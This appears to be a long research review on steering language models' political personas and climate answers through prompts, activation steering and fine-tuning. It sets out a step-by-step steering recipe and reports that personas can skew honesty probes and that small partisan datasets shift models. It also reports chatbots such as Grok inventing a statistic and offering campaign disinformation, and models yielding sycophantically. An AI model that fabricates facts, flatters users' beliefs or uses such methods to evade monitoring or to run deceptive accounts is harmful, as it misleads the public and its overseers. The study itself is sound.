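Real people don't always hold the usual combinations of opinions. A churchgoer might want both high taxes on wealth and traditional family law. Bućan and colleagues tested such mixtures in two smaller experiments, with personas that specified a position on two axes at once. Every model came closer to the familiar combinations, left with progressive and right with traditional, than to the crossed ones. The four positions that Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini reached enclosed no more than about 15% of the available area, compared with up to 39% for the other models. Personas also shifted opinions they didn't specify. One that called for free markets and strong authority, without mentioning tradition, made every model traditionalist.

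*Navigating the digital spectrum* reports the same weakness in open-weight models. With the smallest model excluded, an authoritarian-left persona moved 74% of economic answers in the intended direction but only 48% of social answers, slightly worse than chance. Refusals can't account for the low social figure, because an automated search found explicit refusals in only 0.04% of the models' written explanations on the social items.

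The quiz's scoring may partly explain the low authoritarianism scores. Gemma 3 27B, playing an authoritarian leftist, rejected a proposition about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. The quiz scores that answer as libertarian, but a real communist hardliner might well give it. A low authoritarianism score therefore doesn't always show that the model has failed to play its part.

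### Distance moved and distance remaining

Several studies have reported that models are easier to push to the right than to the left, but whether this is true depends on what is measured. For example, a model might default to 70 on a scale from 0 (far right) to 100 (far left).

| | Left persona | Right persona |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 70 | 70 |
| Final position | 95 | 10 |
| Displacement (distance moved) | 25 | 60 |
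| Distance remaining to the extreme | 5 | 10 |

The model moved more than twice as far to the right as to the left, yet it came closer to the left-wing target than to the right-wing one. The displacement measure is biased towards whichever direction gives the model more room to move. The last row shows what Bućan and colleagues call proximity, which is more useful to an operator, who cares where the persona ends up.

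On economic questions, the most extreme right-wing persona moved the models 52 points on average and the most extreme left-wing one moved them 38. But the models ended closer to the left-wing target, 8 points away compared with 11 for the right-wing one. The researchers conclude that the models appeared easier to steer right because they had further to move in that direction, since six of the seven began on the economic left and all seven began on the progressive side.

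On the axis from authority to liberty, by contrast, the starting point can't explain much of the difference between the personas' effects, because the average began at 56, near the middle. The authoritarian persona moved it 50 points, to within 6 of the extreme, while the libertarian persona moved it 29 points, to about 15 short of the opposite extreme. The wording of the personas or of the questionnaire might be responsible.

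*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) had seven open-weight models take the Political Compass test as each of 200,000 invented people, then again with "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" added to each description. The right-authoritarian label had the larger effect in most comparisons. In Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, it moved the average persona 4.7 points on the economic axis and 7.2 on the social axis, against 1.0 and 1.9 for the left-libertarian label. The personas already clustered in the left-libertarian quarter, so they had less room to move in that direction. But the two labels would have used the same share of the available room only if the average persona had started at around −6 on both axes, which run from −10 to 10. If it started closer to the centre, the lack of room explains only part of the difference.

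Three of the four small models, those with seven or eight billion parameters, became more economically right-wing when told they were left-libertarian. All the models with 70 billion parameters or more moved left as intended. A lack of room to move left cannot explain why three small models moved right. They may have responded more to "libertarian" than to "left", since Americans usually use "libertarian" for someone who favours free markets.

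Törnberg and Schimmel report that the conservative user moved their models eight times as far as the progressive one did, but a similar calculation shrinks this gap. Their ratio compares whole distributions of answers. Measured instead by the share of answers closer to the Democrats', using the midpoints of the ranges they report, the progressive user moved the models about 58% of the way from their default to 100%, and the conservative user moved them about 61% of the way from their default to zero. Törnberg and Schimmel favour a ceiling effect as the explanation, because the models that leaned furthest left at the start also moved furthest right. That correlation is weak evidence with only six models, but the similarity of the two percentages also supports a ceiling effect.

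### Why some prompts do very little

Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) found in *Political Plasticity* that system prompts were largely ineffective, which seems to contradict Bućan and colleagues. Bianchi's team asked models yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom, such as whether the state should stop using taxes to subsidise art. Their first system prompts were single sentences, such as an instruction to behave as a person with a left or right ideology. Most models gave nearly the same answers either way. The clear exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and the tiny Gemma 2 2B.

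The researchers then moved the political cues to the user's message. Before each test question, they placed four other political questions with answers already filled in, either all left-wing or all right-wing. This substantially shifted the answers to the test questions, mainly on economics, and the effect grew as the number of examples rose from one to nine.

Bućan and colleagues wrote prompts of whole paragraphs, but their length explains only part of the conflict. In a second experiment, Bianchi and colleagues added stated positions on nine topics to the system prompt, including abortion, guns and climate change, and did little better. Bućan and colleagues also gave DeepSeek a politically neutral persona as long as the radical ones. It moved the model by 4 points, against an average of 38 for the four most extreme political personas. The content of the added text evidently matters more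 than its length, and small models may not use the detail anyway.

Model size also helps explain the differing results, but not consistently. Eight of the models that Bianchi and colleagues tested had between one and eight billion parameters, while Bućan and colleagues used large commercial ones. Yet GPT-4.1 barely responded to the short prompts, while the much smaller Gemma 2 2B did respond. Size also can't explain why Llama 3.3 70B responded so differently in two studies. In the study by Bernardelle and colleagues, a two-word label moved it by 5.2 points on the economic axis and 6.9 on the social one. In the last experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, nine example answers in English had practically no effect on it. But the two studies used different kinds of instructions. Bernardelle and colleagues told the model to impersonate somebody, whereas a list of answered questions leaves the model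 to infer that it should continue in the same political spirit.

The wording of the questions may matter most. In the original set, "yes" always favoured more freedom. Bianchi and colleagues rewrote the questions so that "yes" favoured less, which should have made a steered model swap its answers. In most models, the gap between left and right prompts instead grew and reversed, as if left-wing examples had pushed the answers to the right. Only the Gemma and GPT-5 models kept shifting as intended. When the researchers mixed both kinds of question, the two GPT-5 models still moved on both axes in all six languages tested, while most of the others moved little. Much of the earlier success of example answers was therefore probably an artefact of how the questions were worded.

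The effect of a prompt also depends on how closely the questions resemble the instructions. On the steerability index of Miehling and colleagues, where 1 is the whole distance between the extremes, a single principle in the system prompt gave Llama 3 8B a score of 0.17 towards a set of political traits and 0.50 away from them. IBM's Granite 7B scored 0.05 and 0.18. Miehling and colleagues drew the principle and the test statements from the same list for each trait, so the model only had to match similar opinions. Llama 3 8B hardly reacted to the short prompts of Bianchi and colleagues. To answer a question about arts subsidies from a prompt such as "right ideology", a model has to have learned which opinions go together.

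An operator can make the task easier by stating the persona's view on the campaign's topic. It is harder to write a persona that also gives suitable answers on subjects the operator didn't foresee.

### Personas that endorse other people's messages

Running an account also means liking and sharing what others post. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues studied this using six small open-weight models. They told each model it was a "typical", "left-leaning" or "right-leaning" social media user and asked it to rate how likely it was to endorse a message, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). The messages were 7,730 real tweets about the war in Ukraine and 3,532 passages from news articles. Human annotators had marked half of them as using slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear.

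| Average endorsement | Typical user | Left-leaning | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets without these techniques | 2.92 | 3.36 | 3.43 |
| Tweets with them | 2.10 | 2.41 | 3.43 |
| News without them | 3.18 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| News with them | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.55 |

The left- and right-leaning personas differed by less than a tenth of a point on plain tweets but by a full point on tweets that used the techniques, because only the left-leaning persona marked those tweets down. The difference was about half as large for news. So a label of a word or two can change a small model's behaviour considerably on some tasks, despite the results of Bianchi and colleagues.

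The study compared different messages instead of adding slogans to neutral ones, so the tweets with name-calling may also have differed in which side of the war they took. The right-leaning persona might have been agreeing with that position rather than being persuaded by the name-calling, so the results don't establish that right-leaning personas are more gullible. The study also had no human ratings of the same messages, so the results don't show whether real partisans would have differed as much.

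### Whether ticked boxes predict written answers

An operator needs a model to write posts and replies rather than answer multiple-choice questions. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed earlier studies that used the Political Compass and found that most had forced models to pick an option. When the researchers stopped forcing a choice, the models gave substantively different answers. The answers also changed with the method of forcing a choice, with paraphrases of the propositions, and when the models could reply freely.

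Forced choice is still useful for imitating surveys. *QSTN* (2025) compared eight ways of getting answers from ten open-weight models and found that restricting the options gave the best match to people's answers on closed survey questions. That makes sense, since people answering those questions also have to tick a box. But the result provides little evidence of how a model writes in a conversation.

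These problems weaken the evidence about exactly where models start more than the evidence that prompts can move them a long way. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, the choice of language alone often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point compass. Letting a model reason at length before choosing appeared to move it by almost 2 points on economics, though only 12 prompts per model allowed an exact comparison. Shifts of that size could easily change the ranking of models by default leaning, but they are too small to account for the effect of a strong persona. Gemma 3 12B, for example, went from −2.7 by default to −7.4 as a Marxist and +6.9 as a believer in laissez-faire.

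Free-text answers are difficult to score because someone has to decide what position each one takes. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues limited answers to 50 words and had three models score each one on a five-point scale, with the source model and condition hidden. They used the middle score and had people check a sample. When a prompt containing a short biography got no usable answer, they retried it up to five times, and they left prompts that still failed out of the analysis of political stance. Retrying and excluding failures is reasonable for measuring what models say when they answer, but it removes most of the information about whether they answer at all.

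Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six commercial systems and treated a refusal to take a position as a result in itself. The simulated user revealed a political identity in small talk, asked about one topic and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT took a position that matched each user's politics, Gemma refused everyone, and Claude answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Every system agreed with the user about pineapple on pizza, so the refusals are specific to politics. In the forced-choice test by Bućan and colleagues, Claude answered almost every item. Two models can therefore look equally willing to discuss politics on a questionnaire even if one of them would avoid the subject in conversation.

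Timoneda's users talked to ordinary assistants with no persona in the system prompt, and a persona might well overcome the assistants' reticence. Bućan and colleagues measured a persona's starting position and left free text and longer conversations to future work. An account on a public forum, however, has to hold its position while strangers argue with it. Nogueira and colleagues, whom Timoneda cites, found that sustained argument over several turns produced two to three times as much sycophancy as a direct question. If personas give way as assistants do, an account that starts out opposing the carbon tax could concede the point once a neighbour keeps arguing.

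## Persona tests on climate change

An account that gives way on the carbon tax has changed its position on a question with no single correct answer. How high the tax should be depends on how much weight someone gives to fuel bills now and to damage later, and well-informed people can disagree about that indefinitely. The evidence does settle whether human activity is the main cause of recent warming. A persona that changes a model's answer about the tax may therefore be a good impersonation, but if it leads the model to deny the human cause of warming, the model's statement is false even when it suits the character.

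### A German survey put to 31 models

Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, mostly studied values. They gave 31 models 17 statements from the German government's biennial survey of environmental attitudes, which 2,552 people answered in 2024. Seven statements measure what the survey calls affect, such as anger that Germany is missing its climate targets. Ten measure cognition, such as the belief that industrial societies have already passed the natural limits to growth. Each set produces a score from 0 to 10, with 10 the most environmentally conscious. The models had to judge each statement by the best information available to them and reply with only a number.

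Nineteen of the 31 models scored above the German average on both scales, and four scored below it on both. The difference was modest, since 22 models fell within one standard deviation of the average, as do about two thirds of Germans. Neither a model's size nor its country of origin explained its scores, though both Grok models were among the six lowest. All the models recommended behaviour changes that would reduce a person's emissions, by anything from under one tonne to about five tonnes a year.

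Kunkel and colleagues note that the cognition score does not test knowledge of specific facts, such as the emissions from producing a kilo of beef. Most of the ten statements call for a judgement, for instance on whether everyone should accept a lower standard of living. The two closest to factual claims, that climate change threatens livelihoods in Germany and that people greatly exaggerate its consequences, count towards the affect score. A persona that lowers either score therefore does not necessarily make the model less accurate.

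One pair of questions comes closer to separating facts from values. The researchers asked the models what a tonne of carbon dioxide costs society and what emitting a tonne should cost. Most models gave the same figure for both or a higher one for the cost to society, perhaps because "should" brings in other concerns, such as what households can afford. Most answers were between 50 and 200 euros, below the German Environment Agency's damage estimate of 300 euros. That estimate also involves a value judgement, because it counts harm slightly less for each year it lies in the future. Giving future people's losses full weight would produce a higher number.

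### "You are" and "I am"

The persona test covered three of the models and six occupations, including a sustainability manager, a scientist and an economically liberal politician. In one version the prompt assigned the role to the model ("You are the CFO of a large corporation"). In the other it described the user ("I am the CFO of a large corporation"), and the researchers treated any shift as a sign of sycophancy. They measured each shift as a distance on a plane with affect on one axis and cognition on the other:

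√((change in affect)² + (change in cognition)²)

If a model scores 7 on affect and 8 on cognition by default, and 5.8 and 6.4 as a CFO, its scores fall by 1.2 and 1.6, and the distance between the two pairs of scores is 2. The largest possible distance is about 14.

Kunkel and colleagues also gave the models first-person descriptions of five attitude groups from the survey. The groups ranged from "committed" environmentalists to two kinds of opponent, one populist and one neoliberal. The last column shows the average distance between the models' answers and the groups' actual positions.

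| Model | Average shift, "You are" | Average shift, "I am" | Average miss from real groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 | 1.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 | 2.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 | 2.25 |

Grok's scores shifted most when it was given a role. Claude was the only model whose scores shifted more in response to the user's occupation than to its own. The environmental charity persona raised all three models' scores, while the liberal politician persona tended to lower them. The distances in the table ignore direction, so these opposite shifts add up instead of cancelling out.

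Another of the study's measures is the distance between a model's average position across all the "you are" roles and its average across the "I am" roles. For GPT-5.2 this distance was only 0.10, which Kunkel and colleagues take to mean that the form of address hardly mattered. But the "you are" prompts moved GPT-5.2 about 70% further than the "I am" prompts did. The distance is probably small because greener and less green roles offset one another in the averages.

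It is also unclear how much of the "I am" shift is sycophancy, because many of the survey's statements are in the first person. A model that reads "I am the CFO of a large corporation" and then has to rate "It makes me angry" could reasonably take "me" to mean the CFO and predict the CFO's answer.

The errors are large considering how much the prompts revealed about each group's views. The prompt for the populist group, for example, explicitly states that the ecological crisis is not that dramatic and that politics should focus on ordinary people's needs. The models' answers were still off by about two points on average, in most cases more than the answers shifted when a model was assigned an occupation. Descriptions of the two opposing groups lowered affect scores but did not always lower cognition scores, so the simulated opponents expressed less concern about the environment but might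 still accept much of the environmentalist argument. The average error doesn't show whether a persona overshot or undershot, or how much the description improved on the model's default answers.

### Politics inferred from other remarks

A chatbot that remembers past conversations can pick up a user's politics from remarks on other subjects. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT four opinions typical of either a Republican or a Democratic voter, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without mentioning a party or the climate. They stored the opinions either in ChatGPT's memory or in its custom instructions, a box where users describe themselves, and then asked eight questions in new chats. For comparison, they also asked the questions with no opinions stored.

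When the researchers asked for the world's three biggest problems, climate change came first for the blank user and for both versions of the Democrat. For the Republican, environmental degradation came third when the opinions were in memory, but technological disruption and misinformation replaced it when they were in the custom instructions. The advice on improving the world also differed. One list for the Democrat included pressing governments and businesses to meet their sustainability goals, while one for the Republican included support for clean technology without "overregulation".

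ChatGPT gave all users much the same answer when asked directly how climate change affects the world. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu scored each pair of answers by dividing the number of distinct words the answers shared by the number of distinct words in both combined. Scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.40 for this question and from 0.12 to 0.40 for the question about ways to improve the world. Users' inferred politics seems to have affected how prominently climate change featured in answers more than how ChatGPT described its effects. But ChatGPT answered most questions only once per user, so chance could account for some of the differences. The researchers also did not check the answers for accuracy.

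Fu and colleagues used 450 policy dilemmas, some of them about energy. They controlled the facts more tightly by keeping each account of events the same, whatever identity or opinion the user revealed. In one account, stricter air-quality standards had led to 22% more investment in new renewable projects and 12% higher compliance spending by manufacturers. A shift in the model's stance therefore reflects how it selected and weighed those facts. When users revealed both an identity and an opinion, the shift was generally smaller than the sum of the two separate shifts.

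### Whether the facts move too

In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested three small, older open-weight models directly on factual claims. Some prompts covered established findings, such as the human cause of warming since 1950, and others presented a common myth for the model to correct. Cheon kept the questions the same but varied the user's attitude, which was neutral, concerned, mildly sceptical or strongly sceptical.

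In single exchanges about climate, none of the three models hedged more with a sceptic or presented settled science as one view among several, as a model that was sycophantic about facts would. Llama 3.1 8B used about three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus with a strong sceptic as with a neutral user. Qwen2.5 7B also asserted it more, though in a softer tone, and Mistral 7B hardly changed. The effect on Llama was modest in substance. An independent judge who compared pairs of its answers rated the one written for the sceptic as more assertive 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *Conversational AI and equity through assessing GPT-3’s communication with diverse social groups* found something similar in an earlier model, which cited outside links more often when talking to people with minority opinions on climate change.

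Mistral's answers may have stayed steady largely because its activations barely reflected the user's scepticism, rather than because of a commitment to the facts. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral.

Over a five-turn conversation with increasing pressure, ending in open conspiracy theory, Llama's statements of fact became less assertive by 0.38 points. Its corrections of myths became more assertive by 0.50 points, so its average assertiveness score fell only from 2.63 to 2.54. On vaccines, Llama's corrections of myths weakened even in a single exchange.

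Global Witness' *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025) found wide differences between commercial chatbots. The campaign group tested Grok, ChatGPT and Meta AI during the COP30 climate conference. Without mentioning the climate, its investigators introduced themselves either as a user who trusted scientists and mainstream media, or as one who thought that Covid-19 wasn't real and vaccines were dangerous, and who preferred to get information from online influencers.

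Grok gave the first user sound information. It told the second that the climate crisis was "uncertain" and cited a UN projection of a 15% calorie shortfall by 2030 under net-zero policies, which Global Witness could not find. It also drafted a social media post for the second user with the hashtag #ClimateScam and offered, unprompted, to make its posts more outrageous. A few sentences about science and the pandemic were enough to get this campaign material from Grok, although nobody had assigned it a persona. ChatGPT pointed the second user to some climate sceptics, but it also stated the scientific consensus and warned that scientists dispute many of the sceptics' claims. One of its answers still treated whether the sky is getting warmer as an open question. Meta AI gave both users much the same information.

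The test covered one scripted conversation per user and chatbot, so it shows that such answers occur but not how often. A model can also blur the facts without any cue from the user. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* quotes default answers in which Grok described the urgency of climate change as a matter of "perspective" and criticised extreme rhetoric "on both sides". Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist who has tested several chatbots, told the magazine that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini echoed the scientific consensus.

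All these tests of factual claims either varied what the model knew about its user or used no cue. None assigned the model a persona and then checked its facts. An operator who wants a persona to deny global warming can write the denial into the prompt. It is less clear whether a persona with no stated view of climate science, such as the retired oil-field mechanic, would lead the model to get the facts wrong because the errors seem to fit the character.

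### Service and error

Adapting advice to a user's values can make it more useful. A finance chief and a charity worker asking about carbon prices need to hear different considerations first. ChatGPT did this well at one point in the Global Witness test, when it rightly suggested to the conspiratorial user that investing in efficiency could make economic sense even for someone who doubts the mainstream account of climate change.

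Adapting the facts to the user is an error. Citing a nonexistent calorie projection is just as wrong when the user distrusts scientists, and that user may be the least likely to check it. Global Witness argues that people who are receptive to disinformation deserve reliable information too. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu would let chatbots personalise their responses to some tasks, but not to requests for information.

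That rule would be hard to apply, because a model can mislead by choosing which facts to mention. It could tell a conservative only about the compliance costs of an air-quality regulation and a progressive only about the new investment. Both accounts would be true, but they would leave the two users with different impressions of the regulation. Fu and colleagues had their judges flag this as "selection bias", separately from moral judgements that went beyond the evidence. ChatGPT's different rankings of the world's problems are easier to defend, because a ranking depends on values and users who asked directly about climate change all got much the same account.

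Whether a model's denial of the human cause of warming misleads people also depends on where it appears. It misleads nobody in a debate exercise, but if a synthetic persona posts it on a town forum, readers get a false claim and false evidence that a neighbour believes it.

### Synthetic respondents and global warming

A synthetic respondent is a persona that answers survey questions in place of a human. To represent people accurately, it sometimes has to give factually wrong answers. One survey found that about 73% of American adults believe global warming is happening, so about 27% of a synthetic sample that matches this result should not say yes.

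Lee, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against national surveys from 2017 and 2021 in *Can large language models estimate public opinion about global warming?* In a typical prompt, they told the model that it was a Black woman aged 30 to 44 and asked whether she believed global warming was happening. Given only demographic details, the models could reproduce people's presidential votes but not their views on global warming. They predicted that nearly everyone believed it was happening, according to George Mason University's 2024 summary of the same title. A brief demographic description was apparently not enough to move these models away from the correct answer.

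The results improved when the prompts added three more facts about each respondent: how important they considered global warming, how often they discussed it with family and friends, and whether they knew that scientists agree about it. GPT-4's accuracy then ranged from 53% to 91% across beliefs and attitudes. These facts make the task much easier, though, because someone who finds the issue unimportant and thinks scientists disagree about it has almost answered the question already. Researchers also have to survey people to learn them. Even with this help, GPT-4 underestimated how many Black Americans believe that global warming is happening. Both models are now old, but *Simulating Public Opinion*, a later comparison of language models with conventional statistical methods, also concludes that demographic traits alone are often insufficient.

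### Predicting what people think others think

Estimating what people believe about other people's opinions is harder still. In a January preprint, *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) asked four models to predict survey results from 125 countries. The survey asked people how many of their compatriots they thought would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. The best model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had an average error of about 5 percentage points and a correlation of 0.77 with the survey results. The researchers suggested that models could replace costly surveys in some countries.

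The published version, *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (October 2026), reaches almost the opposite conclusion. The earlier correlation was for the gap between people's actual willingness to give and their perception of others' willingness. The researchers calculated both the true gap and the predicted one from the same survey figure for actual willingness, which varies between countries much more than perceptions do. The two gaps would therefore resemble each other even if the model contributed nothing. The spreads in the published version imply that guessing 41% for every country would have produced a correlation of about 0.8.

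For the perceptions themselves, Claude's correlation was 0.51. Its average error was 5.1 points, only slightly below the 5.4 points from guessing the global average every time. A simple regression on actual willingness had a lower error than both, at 4.0 points. Results varied by model on perceived support for 24 American climate policies, including a carbon tax. The average error was 3.7 points for Llama 4 Maverick and 17 points for GPT-4o mini. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned no predictions, apparently because a filter blocked questions about policy.

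Without the survey figure for actual willingness, the correlations for all four models were close to zero, even when the prompt included a country's average age, education, income and temperature. Powdthavee and Geiger then had a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, estimate actual willingness. Its estimates were wrong by 35 points on average and did not correlate with the real figures. Finding out where people most misjudge their neighbours' views on climate action still requires a survey.

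## Changing a model's politics through training and internal states

Almost all the experiments described so far changed only the model's input text. Someone with deeper access can also change the model's internal states while it generates text, or its parameters beforehand. Either method might fix a weakness of persona prompts, which often produce unsuitable answers on subjects the prompt writer didn't foresee.

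### Finding a partisan direction

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, passes text through 32 layers of computation. After each layer it holds a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. Activation steering treats such a list as a point, h, in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The usual recipe has four steps:

1. Run many left-wing and right-wing texts through the model and save h for each one.
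2. Fit a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the text is right-wing.
3. Scale the list of weights to length 1 and call it v. This is the direction in which states become more right-wing, as far as the probe can tell.
4. While the model generates text, replace h at a chosen layer with h + αv and let the later layers carry on from there.

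A positive α pushes to the right, a negative one to the left, and its size sets the strength. For example, suppose the state had two numbers instead of 4,096, with h = (2, 5) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Its partisan score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2. Steering with α = 1 changes the state to (2.6, 5.8) and the score to 6.2. A related operation, ablation, subtracts 5.2v from h, leaving a score of zero, which should remove the partisan content.

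For *The Amplifying Mirror*, the political scientist Wendy Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through Llama 3.1 8B and fitted a probe at every layer to separate Republican tweets from Democratic ones. At layer 18 the probe reached an AUC of 0.945, which is the chance that it scores a random Republican tweet higher than a random Democratic one. On tweets held back from the fitting, the AUC was 0.935. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64.4% of the time. AUC and accuracy measure different things, but the model evidently holds more partisan information than its answers show.

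The direction captures whatever distinguishes the two parties' tweets, which is not quite the same as ideology. When Tam broke the model's internal states down into narrower features, one of the most Republican responded to attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration and energy, so part of the direction may represent being in opposition. Another prominent feature responded to angry language from both parties.

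### What happened when Tam turned the dial

Tam then steered the model at layer 18 on 150 prompts, most of them the beginnings of sentences about contested issues. The push was 15% to 30% of the length of h. The paper calls the resulting changes "systematic and predictable" and prints completions for five of the political prompts. This table summarises those completions.

| Prompt | Pushed left | Pushed right | Direction removed |
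|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare for All | Favourable | Hostile | Hostile |
| A $15 minimum wage | Stresses benefits | Stresses costs | Mixed |
| Repealing Obamacare | Hostile | Hostile | Hostile |
| Packing the Supreme Court | Hostile | Defends its legality | Hostile |
| Bernie Sanders | "a champion of the working class" | "the radical left" | Plain biography |

Seven of the ten steered completions fit the intended direction, and the other three run against it. When steered to the right, the model listed medical charities that oppose repealing Obamacare. It called court-packing a "grave threat" to democracy when steered to the left. When steered to the right, it described the idea as a power grab by Trump but then argued that a court of 13 would be constitutional. Tam treats the Obamacare pair as a change of style, since one completion quotes a politician and the other cites professional associations.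 That is a fair description, but an operator who wanted a persona to support repeal would count it as a failure. The examples show that steering can reverse a stance, but the paper gives no success rate for all 150 prompts.

Removing the direction did not make the model neutral either. Tam says that ablation reduces partisan content but is "not a guarantee of neutrality", and suggests that the model's lean may be spread throughout its parameters, that partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or that later layers may restore what ablation removed.

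Some completions contained invented quotations from real people. The court-packing line was presented as a remark by Barack Obama at a fundraiser, and the weakest steering to the right produced a tax estimate attributed to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks. Tam could not trace either statement. Such quotations could help a propagandist mislead readers, since the speakers usually suit the position. But an invented byline also appeared when the direction was absent, and the table has no column for the model without any intervention. A small model that continues half-sentences may fabricate sources even without steering.

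Steering also changed the model's answers to some prompts that don't mention politics. Asked for the best places to move to, the model suggested Austin and Portland when steered left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right. Its advice on home energy hardly changed.

### Essays, questionnaires and other languages

An earlier experiment gives a better idea of how reliably a model's internal states indicate political position. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three older models, each with about seven billion parameters, to write as each of 552 American politicians. They then fitted probes to predict the politicians' positions on a standard scale derived from their votes. They probed attention heads, which are small components within each layer, instead of the layer's whole state. The best probes'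 predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real positions, against about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the labels. The same probes also predicted the slant of 400 news outlets, so they had picked up more than a memorised list of voting scores.

Kim and colleagues steered the models by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to between 16 and 96 attention heads at once, scaled to how much each head normally varies. They generated 1,134 short essays on nine issues at seven steering strengths. They used GPT-4o to rate the slant of each essay, after finding that its ratings of a sample closely matched those of ten people from across the political spectrum. The correlation between strength and slant was 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Squaring these figures suggests that steering strength explained about 37% of the variation in slant for Llama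 2 and about 15% for the other two. Steering worked most consistently on immigration and abortion, and least consistently on free speech and trust in science.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steered the same Llama model as Tam but measured the effect with the Political Compass. Their steering direction was the model's average internal state for liberal texts minus its average for conservative ones. In English, steering moved the model's position as intended under all 11 wordings of the instructions and produced almost no unusable answers.

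Directions learned from English text also shifted the answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, but often made many of them unusable. At a medium strength, steering the model to the left in Turkish raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62, so the political position measured afterward rests on fewer than half of the questions. Steering to the right in Romanian raised the number from 2.9 to 25.6, while Slovenian was barely affected at that strength. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by rotating each language's internal states to line up with the English ones before steering.

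In English too, Kim and colleagues found that essays became incoherent when the steering was too strong. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), a study of 50 behaviours, found that a trait generally becomes more visible as steering gets stronger, then less visible. It also found that how cleanly a direction separates two classes of text does not predict how well it steers. Tam's 0.945 is therefore evidence that the model represents partisanship, but weak evidence of how far anyone can exploit it. In Tam's data, a direction based on the difference between averages separated the parties much less well, at 0.715, yet Gurgurov and colleagues steered the same model with that kind of direction, though at different places in the network.

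The effectiveness of steering also depends on the text used to derive the direction. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) kept the intervention the same and changed only which internal states the direction came from. The most effective directions came from states just before the model produced the behaviour, not from text that already contained it. Results from a direction taken from politicians' finished tweets may therefore understate how effective steering can be.

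A single left–right axis also combines unrelated opinions. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show that Llama 3 8B's representation of free markets, which they class as right-wing, overlaps with its representation of civil liberty, which they class as left-wing. They learn separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions and report that these can steer eight open models. In principle, an operator could use these directions to give a persona an unusual mix of views, such as support for high wealth taxes and traditional family law, which persona prompts struggle to produce.

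### Prompts rearrange the internal map

A persona prompt also changes the directions themselves. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican and recorded its internal states for 9,493 common words. Without a persona, how "liberal" a word was in those states was almost unrelated to how "good" it was (a correlation of 0.02). With the liberal persona, more liberal words also tended to be better (0.75), and with the conservative persona the relation reversed and was about as strong (0.79). Concepts shifted in similar ways in seven other models, and the changes resembled differences between liberal and conservative writing.

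Kozlowski and colleagues then tested probes for truth. They trained the probes on uncontroversial statements with no persona, then gave the model a political persona and applied the probes to disputed statements on subjects including climate change. The readings slanted towards the persona's politics. This is relevant to whether a sceptical persona changes a model's grasp of the facts or only what it writes, but it doesn't settle the question, because the probe may be detecting what the character would accept as true. Either explanation is a problem for anyone who hopes to monitor a model's honesty through its internal states, because a probe that works on the ordinary assistant can give misleading readings when the same model is in character.

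### How little training data it takes

The other deep route is fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on chosen examples. Feng and colleagues found in 2023 that models tend to take on the slant of the text they learn from, according to *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024). In 2024, David Rozado tested 24 models with 11 political questionnaires. Most leaned left, but fine-tuning on a limited amount of partisan material moved a model to a chosen position. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) summarises Rozado's result as showing that models can occupy any region of the political spectrum.

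Chen and colleagues tested how much data it takes to change a model's politics and whether a slant learned on one topic spreads to others. They assembled about 6,000 questions on six topics, each with a left-wing and a right-wing answer, and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 answers about one topic. The slant carried over to the other topics. For example, GPT-3.5 trained on right-wing answers about race moved strongly to the right on science. A hundred examples were enough to shift a model, as was a dataset in which only 2% of the examples were partisan. GPT-4 both wrote the answers and judged the results, so it may have rewarded a recognisable style, although its judgments agreed well with those of people and other models.

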